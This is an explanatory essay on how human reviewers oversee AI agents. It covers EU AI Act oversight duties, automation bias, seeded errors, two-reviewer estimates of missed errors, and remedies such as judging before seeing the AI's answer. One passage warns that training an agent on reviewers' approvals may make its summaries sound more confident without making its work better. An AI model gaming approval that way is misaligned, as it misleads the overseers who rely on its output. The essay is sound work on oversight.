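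- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it safely

An additional rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The word "separately" seems to exclude a joint signature, but the article has no rule on whether the second person may know the first one's verdict, which affects how independent the second check is.

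These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The article specifies no catch rate or test. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which could mean that the provider must show that they do, or only that it must supply suitable tools and instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty on automation bias as a duty only to warn about it. They think this would be wrong, because a warning that changes nothing doesn't make oversight effective.

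Laux and Ruschemeier also find the duty badly placed, because Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the workload. They argue that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26, which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This reading is plausible, but no court can enforce it before the duties apply.

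Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking compliance. In one, an auditor with a checklist would ask whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Ana could pass such an audit and still miss 40% of errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) explain that the button isn't enough because an overseer needs both the power to influence the system and enough knowledge to decide when to use it.

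The alternative to a checklist is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and the auditor counts the errors they detect. The test provides better evidence, but it requires experts in such studies, and the results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

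Article 14 makes effectiveness the goal but does not clearly require proof of it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive. They would settle for technical standards that refer to current research.

They also point out a gap in the Act, which is that a promise of human review can exempt a system from the rules about human review. A provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review".

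Data-protection law is stricter on this point. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated score counts as an automated decision if a lender's decision depends decisively on it, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise.

### Why approval rates mislead

A company that wants evidence about its reviewers may begin with data its software already records, such as their approval rates. Some official guidance encourages this. Green cites warnings from European and British data-protection authorities that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

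The approval rate reveals very little about errors. The first merging agent produces 200 bad merges in 10,000 runs, and four reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Merges approved | Bad merges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 200 |
| Ana, who catches 60% and wrongly rejects 5% of good merges | 93.9% | 120 |
| Rejects one merge in 50 at random | 98% | 4 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

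The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, and Ana's lower rate makes her look stricter than both. A company that rewarded frequent rejection would therefore prefer her to the perfect reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for changes instead, such as shorter reviews, fewer disagreements with the agent, or fewer requests for information when more is at stake. These signs are easy to collect and may show where to look more closely, but they are ambiguous, since disagreements also become rarer when the agent improves. And the people who checked circuit boards after a robot had inspected them missed more defects than people working alone, even though they did not rush.

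Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If Ana's manager counts the minutes she spends on each merge, she can leave the screen open while she makes coffee. They also warn against using approvals to train the agent. If reviewers approve confident summaries without reading them closely, the training may make the agent's summaries sound more confident without improving its work.

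### Planting known errors

To find out what Ana misses, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer. Airports create such cases with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine displays a message that the threat was false, and if not, a message that they missed one. The airport can then measure how many false threats its screeners catch during ordinary work, without putting real weapons in bags.

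The company can do the same with *seeded errors*, which are known errors placed in the review stream. It picks two customers it knows are different people and shows Ana a proposal to merge them. The software must discard the merge even if she approves it.

Suppose Ana catches 30 of 50 seeded errors. Her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. She misses many errors, but the test is too small to tell whether she catches half of them or 70%. The company would need about 370 seeded errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied whether airports could use projected images to assess individual screeners, also recommended combining enough data and using a large, representative set of threats.

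We can also use the result to estimate how many real errors Ana missed. If she caught 120 in the same period and catches 60% of them, there were about 120/0.6 = 200, so she missed about 80. Using the ends of the interval instead of 60% gives a range of about 46 to 140 missed errors.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on which errors are seeded. In the programming experiment, nine of the 12 people resolved the billing error, but only one resolved the timetable error. A company that seeded only billing errors would conclude that its reviewers catch 75% of errors. Companies should therefore seed several kinds of error and report a catch rate for each. Ana may also learn to recognise invented cases if they look odd, for instance because the customers have no order history.

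Copies of past errors are more realistic. But somebody eventually found those errors, and the ones still in the database may be harder to spot. The company should also mix in merges it knows are correct, so that it can measure Ana's false alarms.

Seeding also makes errors more common. The better agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 runs, so 50 seeded errors would double the number Ana encounters. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so she may do better during the test than she normally would. If the company tests her for one week a year, the result will probably overstate her usual catch rate. If it seeds errors all year, the result will reflect her normal work, and the seeding may also keep her catch rate up.

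Some experimental evidence supports this benefit. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. But people missed fewer rare targets after the search was interrupted with short sessions in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. These were laboratory searches, so the effect on people who review an agent's work is unknown.

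At two minutes each, 50 seeded errors add only 100 minutes of review for every 10,000 runs. A more serious danger is that Ana will notice a real error and assume it is a test. The software should tell her immediately when she has caught a seeded error, and the company should treat every other rejection as real. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. This is better than cutting her pay, which would give reviewers a reason to tell each other what the seeded errors look like.

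### Errors that neither reviewer found

Two reviewers make it possible to estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. The mathematician George Pólya applied this method to two proofreaders in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976).

Suppose Ana and Ben separately review the same batch. Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, so she seems to catch about two thirds of all errors. If her 20 are two thirds of the total, there are 30:

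estimated total = (errors Ana found × errors Ben found) / errors both found = (20 × 15)/10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unfound. With such small numbers, the estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold, and the true total could easily range from 25 to about 36.

The main assumption is that Ben is no more likely to find an error because Ana found it. If both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, they will have more errors in common and the estimate will be too low. In the earlier example of 10,000 bad merges, 1,000 of them hard to spot, each reviewer finds 9,000, including 8,500 that both find. The formula gives a total of about 9,529. They have found 9,500 between them, so the company would believe that about 29 remain when there are actually 500.

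The company should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum. False alarms make the estimate too high, because two people seldom make the same one. If five of the 20 errors Ana reported were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimate from 30 to about 22, so somebody has to confirm each error before counting it.

If the screen hides birth dates, both reviewers may miss every wrong merge that only a birth date would expose, in which case the estimate will omit them. Seeded errors can reveal this blind spot, but only if somebody thinks to plant that kind. To find blind spots nobody has thought of, the company depends on customers' complaints and on audits that use other records.

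The method also takes a lot of work, because Ben has to review the whole batch, including the merges Ana rejected. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 merges contains only about ten errors, too few for a useful estimate. The method is better suited to material with many errors in one place, such as a long report or a large change to a program.

### Which remedies have evidence

If these tests show that reviewers miss too much, the company can change how they work. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 possible measures, drawn from research on automation and human-computer interaction. They argue for these measures but report no trial of them. Other researchers have tested some of the ideas, though rarely on people who review an agent's work.

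| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with AI advice | The reviewer has to do much of the task |
| Giving reasons against the answer | An experiment on anchoring, without AI | Time, and stock answers |
| Tests specific to the task | People who succeed use them more, but no trial | Expert time to think of the test |
| Workload limits and breaks | Observational data on workload, an old experiment on breaks | More reviewers or less output |
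| Rotation | Proposal | The new reviewer has to catch up |
| Practice without AI | Indirect evidence from pilots | Slower work |

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion is the best-supported way to reduce their errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that relies on user satisfaction may remove them.

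Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore mainly make people more willing to object, without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. This is still useful when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

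If Ana compares every pair of records before she sees the agent's answer, the agent saves her little work, so the company should reserve this method for critical steps. When a task takes an agent hours, a reviewer can't do it herself first, but she could write down beforehand the requirements a correct result must meet. That would also make it harder to lower the standard later to fit what the agent delivered. No experiment has tested whether writing down requirements first helps.

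When reviewers are asked for reasons, the wording of the question probably matters. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low figure. The figure influenced the experts less if they first had to think of arguments against it. If Ana is asked why she is approving a merge, she can type "same name, same address" every time. It would be better to ask her what would show that the records belong to two people, because she can then check for it, in this case by comparing birth dates. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar questions for high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

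In another task at the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, the agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground. As a targeted test, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so a glance at the plot shows whether the data are plausible. But the plot would look much the same if every label were off by one frame, so finding that error takes a different test. The error can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from 0, and MATLAB, which counts from 1.

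Both the tests and the results improved in the second round of the programming experiment, but the experiment could not isolate the effect of the tests. To do that, a trial would have to randomly assign some reviewers to write targeted tests. Targeted tests have one advantage over the other remedies, which is that software can run them on every case once an expert has thought of them.

The evidence on workload comes mainly from observing people at work. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied primary-care clinicians whose software gave them reminders about patients' care. The more reminders clinicians received per visit, the less likely they were to accept each one, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Visits with many reminders may differ in other ways that affect acceptance, and ignoring a reminder isn't the same as approving a bad code merge. Still, the result is a reason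 to remove unnecessary approval requests before adding reviewers.

In Mackworth's clock experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in detection. EU airport rules similarly limit screeners, normally to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. Breaks are therefore a reasonable precaution for anyone who watches an agent live or approves requests for hours.

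Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This may relieve boredom, but a reviewer who takes over in the middle of a long run doesn't know what the agent has already done, so it would be better to change reviewers between runs. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that nobody should give an approval they benefit from, and that companies should remove output targets that discourage careful review. The software company that set out to double each engineer's completed pull requests did roughly the opposite of this last proposal.

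The argument for breaks, rotation, seeded errors and audits is that they do not depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. A tired reviewer may not notice that she is tired, but a scheduled break still happens. This is a good reason to try these measures first, although their effect on people who review agents is untested.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI to preserve skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study did not test whether scheduled practice prevents this, but it suggests that Ana should practise deciding whether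 two customers are the same person rather than operating the merging software.

The company could hide the agent's answer for one merge in 50, so that Ana gets practice and judges before seeing it. She would decide from the order forms, and Ben would settle any disagreement between her and the agent. At six minutes each, this would take 20 hours for every 10,000 merges. The 200 merges judged this way would contain only about four of the first agent's errors, so the company would still need seeded errors to measure Ana's catch rate.
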